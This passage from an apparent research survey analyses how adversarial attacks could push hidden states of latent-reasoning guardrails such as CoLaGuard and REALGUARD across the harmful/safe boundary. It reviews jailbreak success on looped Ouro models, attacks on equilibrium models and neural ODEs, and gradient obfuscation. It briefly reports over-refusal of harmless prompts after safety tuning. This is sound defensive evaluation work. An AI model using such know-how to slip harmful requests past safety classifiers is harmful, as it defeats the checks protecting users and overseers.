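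$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's spectral radius, which gives the long-run rate of growth or decay, is 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. Its operator norm, the most it can enlarge a disturbance in one step, is above 5. Applied six times, the matrix enlarges a disturbance in the second coordinate almost 18-fold, and the decline begins only after the tenth step. The sensitivity once the state has settled is also much worse than the spectral radius suggests. In the scalar case, a rate of 0.9 would give a sensitivity of 10, but here $(I-J)^{-1}$ contains an entry of 500.

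A guardrail that runs for only six steps may stop before a perturbation starts to decline. The effect of the perturbation depends on the product of the Jacobians along the path the guardrail takes. For an error in the starting state, that product is $A_5A_4\cdots A_0$. Errors that enter each time the guardrail rereads the prompt have shorter products because they pass through only the later steps.

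### Displacement and margin

A guardrail's label changes only if an attack moves the hidden state across the boundary between safe and unsafe. As the comparison between CoLaR and CODI suggested, how far the state moves doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. That distance has to be compared with the margin, which is the distance from the original state to the boundary.

Suppose the state is a single number, positive values mean "harmful", and the boundary is at zero. For a harmful prompt, the margin is then the value of the undisturbed state. Each step multiplies the margin by the gain, as it does the displacement, and then adds the evidence of harm from rereading the prompt. If this evidence and the attacker's disguise enter in the same proportion at every step, the ratio of displacement to margin never changes. The gain affects how large both become, but the attack succeeds or fails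 as it would have with no latent steps.

The ratio of displacement to margin changes if rereading the prompt adds proportionally more to one than to the other. Suppose a disguise displaces the first state by 1.25 when the margin is 1, so the guardrail would label the prompt safe if it stopped there. Each later step multiplies both quantities by 1.2, then the disguise adds 0.1 to the displacement and the evidence of harm adds 0.3 to the margin. After six of these steps, the displacement is 4.73 and the margin is 5.96, so the attack fails even though the displacement has almost quadrupled.

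The second row of the table shows the reverse. The disguise starts with a displacement of 0.5, which is too small to succeed, and adds 0.06 at each reading, while the evidence of harm adds nothing after the first reading. Six steps at a gain of 0.8 shrink both the displacement and the margin, but the margin shrinks more, so the attack succeeds.

| Gain | Margin before | Displacement before | Margin after six steps | Displacement after six steps | Label under attack |
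|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 5.96 | 4.73 | Safe, then harmful |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 | Harmful, then safe |

Something similar to the second case happens in a model with a simple enough structure to analyse exactly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a looped attention block to decide which points in a network are connected. Each loop spreads information about connections further, but it also multiplies the part of the state that distinguishes one network from another by a factor that depends on a learned number $\gamma$. After $t$ loops, the total factor is

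$$\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, every state moves towards the same uniform matrix. If $\gamma$ were 0.999, the factor would be 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight. The block eventually outputs connections that do not exist. One block trained with three loops on chains of four points classified chains of 16 points correctly with six loops, but failed with too few or too many loops.

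Training produced this shrinkage because the informative part of the state still contains errors after the few loops used in training, and shrinking it reduces those errors. But shrinking it also reduces the information needed to tell connected points from unconnected ones. A guardrail trained to have very stable latent states could face the same trade-off.

### Applying this to the guardrails

CoLaGuard mixes the hidden state with an average of predicted word embeddings, and its formula implies how an error enters the next step. A small error $\delta$ in the hidden state changes the mixture by

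$$\big(\alpha I + (1-\alpha)C\big)\,\delta, \qquad C = \sum_v \tilde p_v\,(e_v - \bar e)(w_v - \bar w)^\top$$

where $\tilde p_v$ is the probability of candidate word $v$, $e_v$ is its embedding, $w_v$ is the vector used to score it against the hidden state, and the bars denote averages over the candidates. If one word has nearly all the probability, $C$ is close to zero, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ only 60% of the error enters the mixture. With two candidates, $C$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure and 0.25 when it is evenly split. The averaged embedding is therefore most sensitive when the model is undecided.

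The average can also jump, which a Jacobian cannot describe. CoLaGuard keeps only enough candidate words to cover 90% of the probability, so a tiny change can add or remove a word. If the leading word's probability falls just below 90%, the average may move up to a tenth of the way towards the second word.

Even the reduction to 60% may not last. Llama rescales the vectors that enter its attention and feed-forward layers, so those layers respond to the size of an error relative to the vector that contains it. If the hidden state makes up most of the mixture, multiplying it by 0.6 shrinks both the error and the vector and barely changes their ratio. The mixture then passes through the adapter and the whole network, either of which could amplify the remaining error. The fusion formula alone doesn't determine whether CoLaGuard's gain is above or below 1.

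Sai and colleagues plotted average trajectories for harmful and harmless texts. The two move apart over the six steps, which could mean that margins grow. But the same steps might enlarge the shift an attacker causes in the hidden state by as much or more. An attacker can also choose a prompt that starts close to the boundary, so the gap between the averages overstates the margin the attacker has to cross.

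LPG's designers could limit the gain directly through its learned projection, but the training loss described earlier does not do so. Limiting the projection might not be enough anyway. Labovich's Sudoku models used a comparable learned matrix to carry the state into the next loop. The matrix had a spectral radius of 3.90 in one model and 0.65 in another, but the full loop had a spectral radius of 0.96 in both. The rest of the network can therefore offset either amplification or damping by the matrix. LPG also takes ten latent steps, so a gain slightly above 1 would amplify a perturbation more than it would in a guardrail with six.

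REALGUARD feeds the raw hidden state back, without a predicted word or a projection to dampen a perturbation, but it usually takes few steps. The 8B model averages 1.6 steps. Over two steps, gains of 0.8 and 1.2 give totals of 1.80 and 2.20, so the difference is small. The gain matters more for the 3B model, which averages 3.3 steps.

Its variable number of steps creates a different weakness. Liu and colleagues stop the reasoning once the end-of-reasoning probability exceeds 0.7, so a change that raises this probability from 0.69 to 0.71 can end it a step early. The label then depends on a different set of latent states, and the classifier's score can jump by an amount unrelated to the size of $\varepsilon$, as it can when a word enters CoLaGuard's average. Stopping early could help or hurt an attacker, depending on whether the skipped step would have corrected the label.

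LR-GUARD has no recurrence, so the repeated product of $A_k$ does not arise, but its layers can still amplify a perturbation. Islam and colleagues train its latent tokens to match the direction of a teacher's hidden states on the training examples. This training does not limit how quickly the states change as the input moves from one example to another.

After the latent tokens, LR-GUARD writes an intermediate verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", before its final label. A perturbation can affect the final label through this verdict only if it is large enough to change the word. If it is, the final label is based partly on a clear but wrong verdict, which may make the error harder to correct.

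### Measurements in looped models

The most direct measurements come from looped transformers, most of them tiny. Labovich measured the spectral radius of the whole loop in Sudoku models with one or two blocks, using five puzzles for each configuration. The one-block models had about a million parameters. Wherever the state settled, the average radius was between 0.89 and 0.97. In the scalar picture, loops with those radii would multiply a change in the input by a total of about 9 and 33, so even stable loops could be quite sensitive to input changes. Some configurations never settled on any of the five puzzles.

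Normalisation kept many of these loops stable. When Labovich left the rescaling at the end of each loop out of the calculation but kept the same settled states, the radius rose to between 4 and 2,130. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports that normalisation lowers the operator norm of the Jacobian. In a practical model, normalisation also lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average logarithmic rate at which nearby states separate. Coconut's final normalisation layer may offer similar protection.

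Stability did not guarantee correct answers. Two of Labovich's models, with radii of 0.97 and 0.93, settled on four of the five puzzles but solved none of the hard test puzzles.

Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer, always with eight loops, to copy a symbol across a gap. Once its state had settled, the spectral radius was about 0.72 on both inputs tested. But at the eighth loop, where the model gives its answer, the state was still changing. The local radius at that loop was 1.24 on one input and 1.66 on the other, and the operator norms were 2.98 and 2.62. Accuracy was 100% at eight loops, 42% at ten and no better than chance from twelve onward, so the model could no longer do the task once its state had settled.

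CoLaGuard also trains towards a fixed number of steps, six, and may likewise answer while its state is still changing. But it seems far less dependent on the exact number, since it does nearly as well with no latent steps.

Buehlmaier's analysis also explains why a model with a good spectral radius could still be vulnerable to attack. In a looped model where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the radius depends only on how each position's state responds to its own previous value, not on how tokens influence one another. An attacker relies on that influence between tokens, adding words in one place to change a verdict the model computes in another. This influence does affect the operator norm, and it can make a disturbance grow for a while before fading.

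Normalisation can also magnify errors, because it divides by the spread of a vector's components, which is small when the components are nearly equal. In an extreme test, Buehlmaier shrank the state and the reread input until that spread was very small. Disturbances then grew as much as 147-fold over eight loops, though all of them eventually faded. It is unknown whether any ordinary text can push a guardrail's hidden state into this condition.

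These results may not carry over to guardrails. Buehlmaier's trained models had states of at most 32 components per token, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and reread an encoded input in a different way. In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) do not count Coconut's extra thought positions as looping, because those positions lengthen the sequence instead of repeating layers at the same positions.

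### Measurements in latent-reasoning language models

The closest measurements for Coconut-style models come from Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*. They tracked six latent steps in versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2, using 8,792 arithmetic questions. At each step they computed

$$\lambda_t = \log\frac{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|}{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|}$$

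which is positive when the state moves further than it did on the previous step. CODI's values were negative throughout, while Coconut had a sharp positive spike at the third step. They conclude that CODI is a stable attractor and Coconut an unstable, expanding system.

This measure, which they call a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity, follows one trajectory, so it may not show whether the difference between a perturbed and an unperturbed trajectory grows or shrinks. For example, suppose each step halves the first coordinate of the state and multiplies the second by 1.2. A state that moves only along the first coordinate takes smaller and smaller steps and appears to converge, but an error in the second coordinate roughly triples over six steps. The spike in Coconut is therefore weak evidence that Coconut amplifies an attack.

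Duraipandian and colleagues also added random noise to the input embeddings and compared the latent states with the clean ones. This comes closer to measuring the total effect of a change in the prompt. In versions of both models with extra supervision of each latent step, Coconut's states moved further relative to their size than CODI's did at all three noise levels. But Coconut's clean states are smaller, which accounts for some or all of the difference. At the two lower noise levels, states moved more on questions the models got wrong, so sensitivity may be highest where a model is already unsure.

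CODI's apparent stability is weak evidence that it resists attacks. Chen and colleagues found that five-token prefixes still removed most of the accuracy of a version built on a larger model. The prefixes stayed in the context at every latent step, so even a contraction would not make the change disappear.

Single-pass networks and models that reason in words can also amplify perturbations. *No Free Swap* (2026) measured the residual blocks of GPT-2 Medium, which has no loop. The average operator norm fell from 1.82 near the input to 0.75 at layer 20, and in most of the layers examined the norm exceeded 1 on at least some inputs. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes Jacobians for a model that reasons in words, but only for one component of a layer at a time, because a full-sequence Jacobian would take too much memory.

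No one seems to have published $A_k$, $B_k$ or their products for CoLaGuard, LPG or REALGUARD, or compared an attacker's displacement with the margin in any of them. Some of these measurements would be fairly easy to make on CoLaGuard-8B, whose weights are public. The Jacobian from one latent state to the next has about 17 million entries, which fit in memory. The Jacobian from a 500-token prompt to a single latent state has about 8.4 billion entries, but power iteration, which Buehlmaier and Labovich used, can estimate the largest amplification without storing the whole matrix.

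## What attacks on equilibrium, differential-equation and looped networks have shown

Researchers have tested other networks that repeat a computation on their own hidden states with much stronger attacks than they have used on latent-reasoning guardrails. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns image classifiers. In two cases, a network looked robust until researchers corrected the attack. Since 2025, researchers' interest has shifted to looped language models, which are closer to guardrails, but the main evidence on how these models behave under attack dates only from October 2026.

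The image experiments mostly use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker can usually change each colour value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The standard defence, adversarial training, runs such an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the altered pictures correctly.

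### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model, a design from 2019, has a single layer $f$. For an input $x$, a general root-finding algorithm, called the solver, approximates a fixed point $z^* = f(z^*, x)$, which is a state that the layer leaves unchanged. The model then computes the label from this approximation.

Altering a picture moves an equilibrium model's fixed point, as altering a prompt would in a guardrail. Small perturbations can therefore fool the model, although researchers expected it to resist them because a fixed point can attract nearby states. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) report that a model trained without adversarial training classified 92.53% of clean pictures correctly, but none after ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

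They then trained models adversarially, which made the fixed point harder to reach. They measured each state's distance from a fixed point by the relative error $\|f(z,x)-z\| / \|f(z,x)\|$. With eight solver steps, the error stayed above 0.75 throughout, so the model never came close to a fixed point, which took about 18 steps to reach. Penalising large Jacobians more heavily during training, which should make the steps contract more, did not solve the problem.

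Because the solver did not reach the fixed point $z^*$, the attack also followed wrong gradient directions. The usual gradient formula for these models assumes that the solver has reached $z^*$. The table shows how the same eight-step network performed under different attacks.

| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.24 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Usual formula | 79.97 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Usual formula | 80.10 |
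| PGD, 10 steps | Unrolled | 37.07 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Unrolled | 36.39 |
| Square | None needed | 5.95 |

With the usual formula, the attack made the pictures slightly easier to classify. The unrolled gradient instead starts from the solver's last state, takes a few more damped steps,

$$\hat z_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat z_t + \lambda f(\hat z_t, x)$$

and differentiates through them. This halved the accuracy. Square, which searches by trial and error using only the network's outputs, reduced it to about 6%.

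Even when the solver has enough steps, the usual attack also makes earlier states look more robust than they are, because it targets only the final state. In one model with 50 solver steps, reading the label from an early state gave 75.25% accuracy under this attack. When Yang, Pang and Liu instead attacked using estimated gradients for the intermediate states, accuracy fell to 12.44%.

Their best defence used a model trained with unrolled gradients and averaged the states from all the solver steps. The next table compares it with ordinary networks with about the same number of parameters that also had adversarial training. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, including Square.

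| Network | Parameters | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

Yang, Pang and Liu conclude that equilibrium models are about as robust as ordinary networks, or slightly more so. Their AutoAttack results support this, but AutoAttack, usually the stronger attack, was weaker than PGD against both equilibrium models. They suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the approximate gradients it receives. An attacker would use whichever attack works better, and under that attack the equilibrium models score 47.12% and 51.70%, slightly below the 48.51% and 52.19% of their ordinary counterparts. Against an attack that works properly,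 finding a fixed point seems to make little difference to robustness.

A later result is more favourable to iterative networks. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested small image networks in which each layer also receives signals from the layer above, and the whole network settles into a steady state before it classifies the picture. Without adversarial training, the network averaged 0.58 accuracy on CIFAR-10 across four kinds of attack at all strengths tested. A similar network with no feedback scored 0.43, and versions with adversarial training scored 0.60 and 0.61.

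Misleading gradients are a less likely explanation. One of the four attacks was Square, which uses no gradients. The researchers also computed exact gradients through the settling process and found that the attack stopped improving after about 70 steps. However, the average includes weak attacks, so it is a poor guide to accuracy at any given strength. The adversarially trained networks did better against PGD and AutoAttack. The network with feedback also used a different training rule from the one without, so the gain may not come from its repeated computation.

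### What a certificate would guarantee

Some equilibrium models come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the label. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by $m$, and a change of size 1 in the input can alter that lead by at most $L$. Then no change smaller than

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

can flip the label, whatever gradients the attacker uses. Monotone equilibrium models restrict the layer so that a fixed point always exists and the solver always converges to one, which removes the failure described above.

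Yang, Pang and Liu point out that monotone models allow only certain kinds of layer and that certification methods do not scale well. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* that limiting $L$ directly in ordinary networks can also make them less expressive and reduce accuracy too much on complex problems. They add that these networks are still less robust than adversarially trained ones when the attacker may change every pixel slightly.

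A certificate of this kind would be hard to use for text. For example, if a guardrail had a margin of 2 and an $L$ of 10, the certificate would cover changes of up to 0.2. If replacing one word moved its embedding by 1, the certificate would not cover even a single replacement. An attacker can also add words, and the guarantee does not cover changes in the input's length.

### Neural differential equations

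A residual network computes each hidden state by adding a correction to the previous one. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the separate layers with a state that changes in continuous time. A small network gives the rate of change, and a numerical solver uses that rate to compute the output from the input.

In 2019, Hanshu Yan and colleagues reported that neural ODEs resisted attacks better than conventional networks. Huang and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect by making the differential equation stable. They arranged the weights so that, in a simplified linear version of the equation, the state only rotates. Rotation preserves lengths, so a disturbance stays the same size.

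For the full network, they prove that a small enough change to the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the equation runs. The proof does not show that an attacker's change is small enough for this to hold, or that the resulting change in output is smaller than the margin. It also assumes some damping, which most of the experiments set to zero.

In the first tests, SOBlock, an ordinary network with its first layer replaced by a stable ODE, kept 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD without adversarial training. SONet, which uses stable ODEs throughout, did almost as well. Both beat an ordinary network trained with TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training. The same paper then tested the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which uses gradients of a different loss, and SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs.

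| Network | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | PGD, 1,000 steps (%) | CW (%) | SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet-10 with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The stable networks lost their advantage under the CW and SPSA attacks, while the TRADES network kept much of its accuracy. Running PGD for longer would not have revealed SOBlock's weakness, since it still scored 55.43% after 1,000 steps.

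Huang and colleagues traced the illusion of robustness to the solver. Fixed-step solvers take steps of one size, while adaptive solvers estimate their own error and adjust each step accordingly. In a larger version of SOBlock, both fixed-step solvers gave more than 92% accuracy on clean images but 0% under 20 steps of PGD. Adaptive solvers gave between 58% and 71% under the same attack. An ordinary neural ODE without the stable design also gave 0% with fixed steps, but 42.69% with one adaptive solver.

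They argue that the adaptive solver changes its steps as the attack changes the image, which disturbs the gradients that PGD relies on. Consistent with this explanation, loosening one solver's error tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1 raised apparent robustness from 63.87% to 71.20%. However, each solver had its own trained network, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

CoLaGuard resembles the fixed-step networks, which were not robust to begin with, because it also takes a fixed number of steps. REALGUARD is closer to the adaptive networks because its number of steps varies, so a gradient attack that treats that number as fixed could make it look harder to fool than it is.

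### Looped language models under attack

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, trained with up to four loops. The paper reports that the models become safer with more loops, even beyond four.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested whether this holds under attack. They built attacks with a gradient-guided search, a genetic algorithm, and a language model that revises its prompts after each failure. They built attacks against each of four loop counts, then tried every attack at all four. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests, from four benchmarks, that produced a harmful response. The attack rows average over the three methods and the four loop counts used to build the attacks.

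| Model and prompts | One loop | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | 25.88 | 39.26 | 26.92 | 24.44 |
| Ouro-1.4B, attacks | 29.91 | 48.94 | 61.79 | 61.10 |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | 41.07 | 21.72 | 29.64 | 28.32 |
| Ouro-2.6B, attacks | 48.09 | 70.18 | 72.89 | 71.47 |

On plain requests, the larger model was safer with four loops than with one, but the smaller model hardly improved. Under attack, both were much less safe with more loops. For the smaller model, attacks raised the rate of harmful responses by 4 percentage points at one loop and by 37 at four.

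This is the clearest evidence so far that repeating a computation can help against plain harmful requests and hurt against hostile ones. But part of the rise may occur because the model becomes more capable with more loops. Ouro-1.4B scores 41.21% with one loop and 67.45% with four on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A less capable model may fail to follow an elaborate attack or to write a useful harmful answer. The second possibility would not apply to a guardrail, which doesn't write such answers.

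A greater tendency to comply with all prompts does not explain the rise. On harmless prompts that look harmful, Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate went from 4.02% with one loop to 10.08% with four in one benchmark, and from 14.40% to 10.00% in another.

Safety training made the comparison between depths harder to interpret. After supervised fine-tuning, attacks on the 1.4B model succeeded 3.27% of the time with two loops and 42.49% with four. But with two loops the model also refused 62.80% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, compared with 1.20% with four. Much of the apparent safety at two loops may therefore have come from refusing too readily. REALGUARD could have a similar problem, since its effective threshold for "harmful" may vary with the number of steps it runs on a text.

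Attacks built for one depth also worked at others. On Ouro-1.4B, the gradient-guided attacks succeeded 74.14% of the time at the depth they targeted and 54.58% at other depths. When an attacker could try all four versions, one built for each depth, at least one succeeded 89.97% of the time. Varying the depth unpredictably would be a weak defence, at least for this model.

Wang and colleagues propose a training method, SafeBridge, that gives loops two to four their own small adjustments and lets later loops reuse the state from the second. On Ouro-1.4B, SafeBridge reduced the average success rate of attacks from 50.44% to 4.56%, while the best conventional method they tried reduced it to 20.85%. The link to the second loop's state reduced how often responses turned from safe to harmful between consecutive loops, from 7.17% of cases to 1.83%. CoLaGuard already has something similar, because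 each latent step can attend to the earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues reused the same sets of attacks on every trained version of the model, so the attacks did not target SafeBridge. The 4.56% figure therefore does not measure robustness to an adaptive attacker. As with the equilibrium models, attacks designed against SafeBridge might succeed far more often.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, noise twice as large as the starting state reduced Ouro-1.4B's refusals from 73% to 25%. Of 73 answers that changed from refusal to something else, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it. Such a misreading is a fairly safe failure in a chat model, but it could help an attacker get past a guardrail, because the guardrail would judge the harmless version while the protected model received the harmful one.

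### Running past the trained depth

Running a model for more loops than it used in training often makes it less accurate, even without an attacker. Ouro-1.4B's score on MMLU falls from 67.45% at four loops to 64.49% at eight. The 2.6B version trained for extended reasoning falls much further, from 76.44% to 39.26% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. So any increase in Ouro's refusals of plain harmful requests at eight loops comes with worse performance on other tasks.

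*Loopback Transformer* (2026) found the same problem in language models with 191 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Running the smallest model for eight loops raised its prediction loss by 0.454 with an ordinary loop but by only 0.060 with a modified one, so the harm depends on how the loop passes information forward.

Training and access to the input seem to matter too. Huginn, a looped model that rereads its prompt and was trained with a random number of loops, keeps or slightly improves its accuracy as loops are added. Le and colleagues cite its scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, as 58.54% at eight loops, 64.67% at 16 and 65.21% at 32. They caution that such gains don't prove a model can go beyond its training, because Huginn's training already included many loop counts.

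Some small models also remain stable when run for longer than in training. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), models trained with six or eight loops to follow a path through a graph eventually settled on an answer and kept it through 16 loops. By contrast, the connectivity models of Yang, Huang and colleagues fail with too many loops, although training with more loops widens the range of depths at which they work.

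*Loop as a Bridge* (2026) reports that a looped model's written judgements generally became more accurate with more loops, while a simple classifier applied to its hidden states slowly became less accurate. Adding loops to a guardrail might therefore improve its written verdicts but weaken any monitor that relies on its hidden states.

CoLaGuard avoids the problem in normal use because it runs the same number of steps as in training. The problem would arise if an operator gave suspicious texts extra steps, hoping for a more careful verdict. Sai and colleagues report no results with more than six steps.

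### Which lessons apply to six fixed steps

An evaluator with CoLaGuard's weights can differentiate directly through all six steps and does not need the fixed-point formula that misled attacks on equilibrium models.

| Architecture | First claim | Result after a stronger attack | Does the lesson apply to a guardrail with six fixed steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep equilibrium model | A fixed point should resist small changes; one adversarially trained model scored 79.97% under PGD | The same model scored 5.95% under Square; the best models scored 47% to 52%, close to ordinary networks | The gradient error does not, because there is no fixed point to miss. The lack of automatic protection probably does |
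| Monotone equilibrium model | The solver always converges, which helps in proving robustness | No attack within the certified limit can succeed | Hardly; the guardrails have no such certificate, and replacing a word may exceed its limit |
| Stable neural ODE | SOBlock scored 62.35% under PGD without adversarial training | 0% under CW and 11.68% under SPSA | Yes; fixed-step versions scored 0% even under PGD. The adaptive versions are a better guide to REALGUARD |
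| Energy-based network with feedback | Average accuracy of 0.58 under attack, close to adversarially trained networks | The original tests already included Square; adversarially trained networks did better under PGD and AutoAttack | Only weakly, because the network has feedback between layers and settles before it answers |
| Looped language model (Ouro) | Safety improves with more loops | For the 1.4B model, attack success rose from 29.91% at one loop to 61.10% at four | Partly; it is the closest in design, but it has to write a harmful answer, while a guardrail only gives a label |

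## How misleading gradients can make a classifier look robust

The equilibrium models and the stable neural ODEs looked robust at first because the attacks on them followed useless gradients. This is an example of gradient obfuscation, in which gradients are missing, wrong or useless, so gradient-based attacks fail even though successful attacks exist. Some parts of latent-reasoning guardrails could also obfuscate gradients, but written reasoning probably does so much more. This matters because the main evidence against latent reasoning comes from comparing the two under a gradient-based attack.

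### A classifier with no slope

Suppose a guardrail reduces each text to a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and flags the text as harmful if the score $s(x) = 0.45 - x$ is above zero. A harmful text has $x = 0.38$, and the attacker can change $x$ by at most 0.1. The slope of the score is −1 everywhere, so a gradient attack raises $x$ to 0.48, where the score is −0.03 and the text passes as safe.

Now suppose the guardrail rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth before scoring it:

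$$s_r(x) = 0.45 - \frac{\text{round}(10x)}{10}$$

The score is now a step function, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps. Starting from $x = 0.38$, the attack computes a gradient of zero and leaves $x$ unchanged, so an evaluator would record a success rate of 0%. Yet the two classifiers give the same label for every $x$, since both switch from harmful to safe at 0.45. Moving $x$ to 0.48 still gets it labeled safe, and about 15% of random guesses within the attacker's limit also succeed.

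A smooth score can fail in the same way. If the guardrail reports the probability of harm as $1/(1+e^{-500(0.45-x)})$, the labels are again unchanged, but at $x=0.38$ the probability differs from 1 by about $6\times10^{-16}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, so the computed slope is exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients of this kind in two classifiers trained on voting data. The classifiers were often completely confident in their answers, and the paper traced the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

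### The defences of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Each defence's designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks broke six of these completely and succeeded 45% of the time against the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their robustness below what their designers had claimed.

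They distinguish three forms of obfuscation. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect because the defence either contains a step with no useful derivative, like the rounding above, or is numerically unstable. One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack. Pictures altered to fool a different network, without using the target's gradients, cut that to 67%. When Athalye and colleagues computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

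Stochastic gradients arise when a defence behaves randomly, so a gradient computed on one run is unreliable for the next. One such defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and it kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over the random choices.

Gradients can vanish or explode in long chains of computation because many derivatives are multiplied together. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each picture before classification. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical, partly because the gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients and cut accuracy to 9%. They associate vanishing or exploding gradients with defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. CoLaGuard,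 LPG and REALGUARD also reason this way.

The same paper lists five warning signs. The table applies each to the rounded classifier.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | In the rounded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | More steps should make an attack stronger | Absent, because neither attack moves |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more | Present, because trial and error finds 0.48 |
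| An attack with no limit on changes succeeds less than 100% of the time | Some input always gets the other label | Present, because the attack stays at 0.38 |
| Random guesses succeed where gradients fail | A guided search should do better than guessing | Present, because 15% of guesses succeed |
| A larger limit does not increase success | More freedom should help the attacker | Present, because success stays at 0% |

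Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case. The equilibrium models clearly showed the second sign, since an attack that used no gradients was far more effective than one that used them.

The problem persisted after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a newer image defence whose loss surface was covered in small spikes, where a gradient search gets stuck. Switching off the defence's randomness only partly smoothed the surface. Two existing tests for gradient masking would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable.

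### What each part of a latent guardrail does to gradients

The analysis below is deduced from the guardrails' published equations, not from measurements of their gradients.

Repeated latent steps multiply Jacobians, so gradients could in principle vanish or explode, but this is unlikely over only six steps. At a gain of 0.8 per step, about a quarter of a change remains after six steps, compared with $2\times10^{-10}$ after 100. Each step would have to shrink a change to a tenth of its size to reduce it to a millionth in six steps. The gradient also has routes that skip part of the chain, because the guardrail can attend to the text again at the last latent step and when it writes the label. In the arithmetic experiments, Chen and colleagues differentiated through all the latent steps, and the resulting attacks removed most of the models' accuracy, so those gradients were clearly useful.

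A small gradient can also be accurate. If a latent state barely depends on the text, its gradient will be small, but other wordings won't change the state much either, so the small gradient isn't hiding an attack. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* compared the latent inputs that Coconut, built on Llama 3.1 8B, produced for twenty arithmetic questions, and found them nearly identical across questions after two steps. The 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD feeds raw hidden states back in the same way, so it might behave similarly on texts where it takes several steps.

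CoLaGuard's mixture of hidden state and predicted word is more of a concern because the derivative of the averaged word embedding goes to zero as one word takes all the probability. This derivative is the matrix $C$ from the earlier analysis of CoLaGuard's errors.

The filter that keeps only the most likely words makes this happen sooner. If one word has 91% of the probability, it reaches the required 90% by itself, so the filter drops all the others. Rescaling then gives that word a probability of 1, and the derivative is exactly zero. It stays at zero until the word's share falls below 90%, when a second word enters and the average jumps. Whenever the model is this confident, the predicted-word part of the mixture stays constant between jumps, just as it would if CoLaGuard had chosen a word.

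How often this happens is unknown. The original method, *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, trains the model to take latent steps where it gave the next word a low probability. The derivative is likely to be larger at those points. CoLaGuard takes its latent steps whatever probability it gave the next word, so more of them may fall on the flat parts, where the derivative is small.

The hidden state makes up the other 60% of the mixture, and its derivative does not disappear, so a gradient attack on CoLaGuard would lose only some of the information. The risk would be greater in a guardrail that fed back only the averaged embedding, as the existing method Soft-Thinking does, because no gradient would pass through a step where the model was confident.

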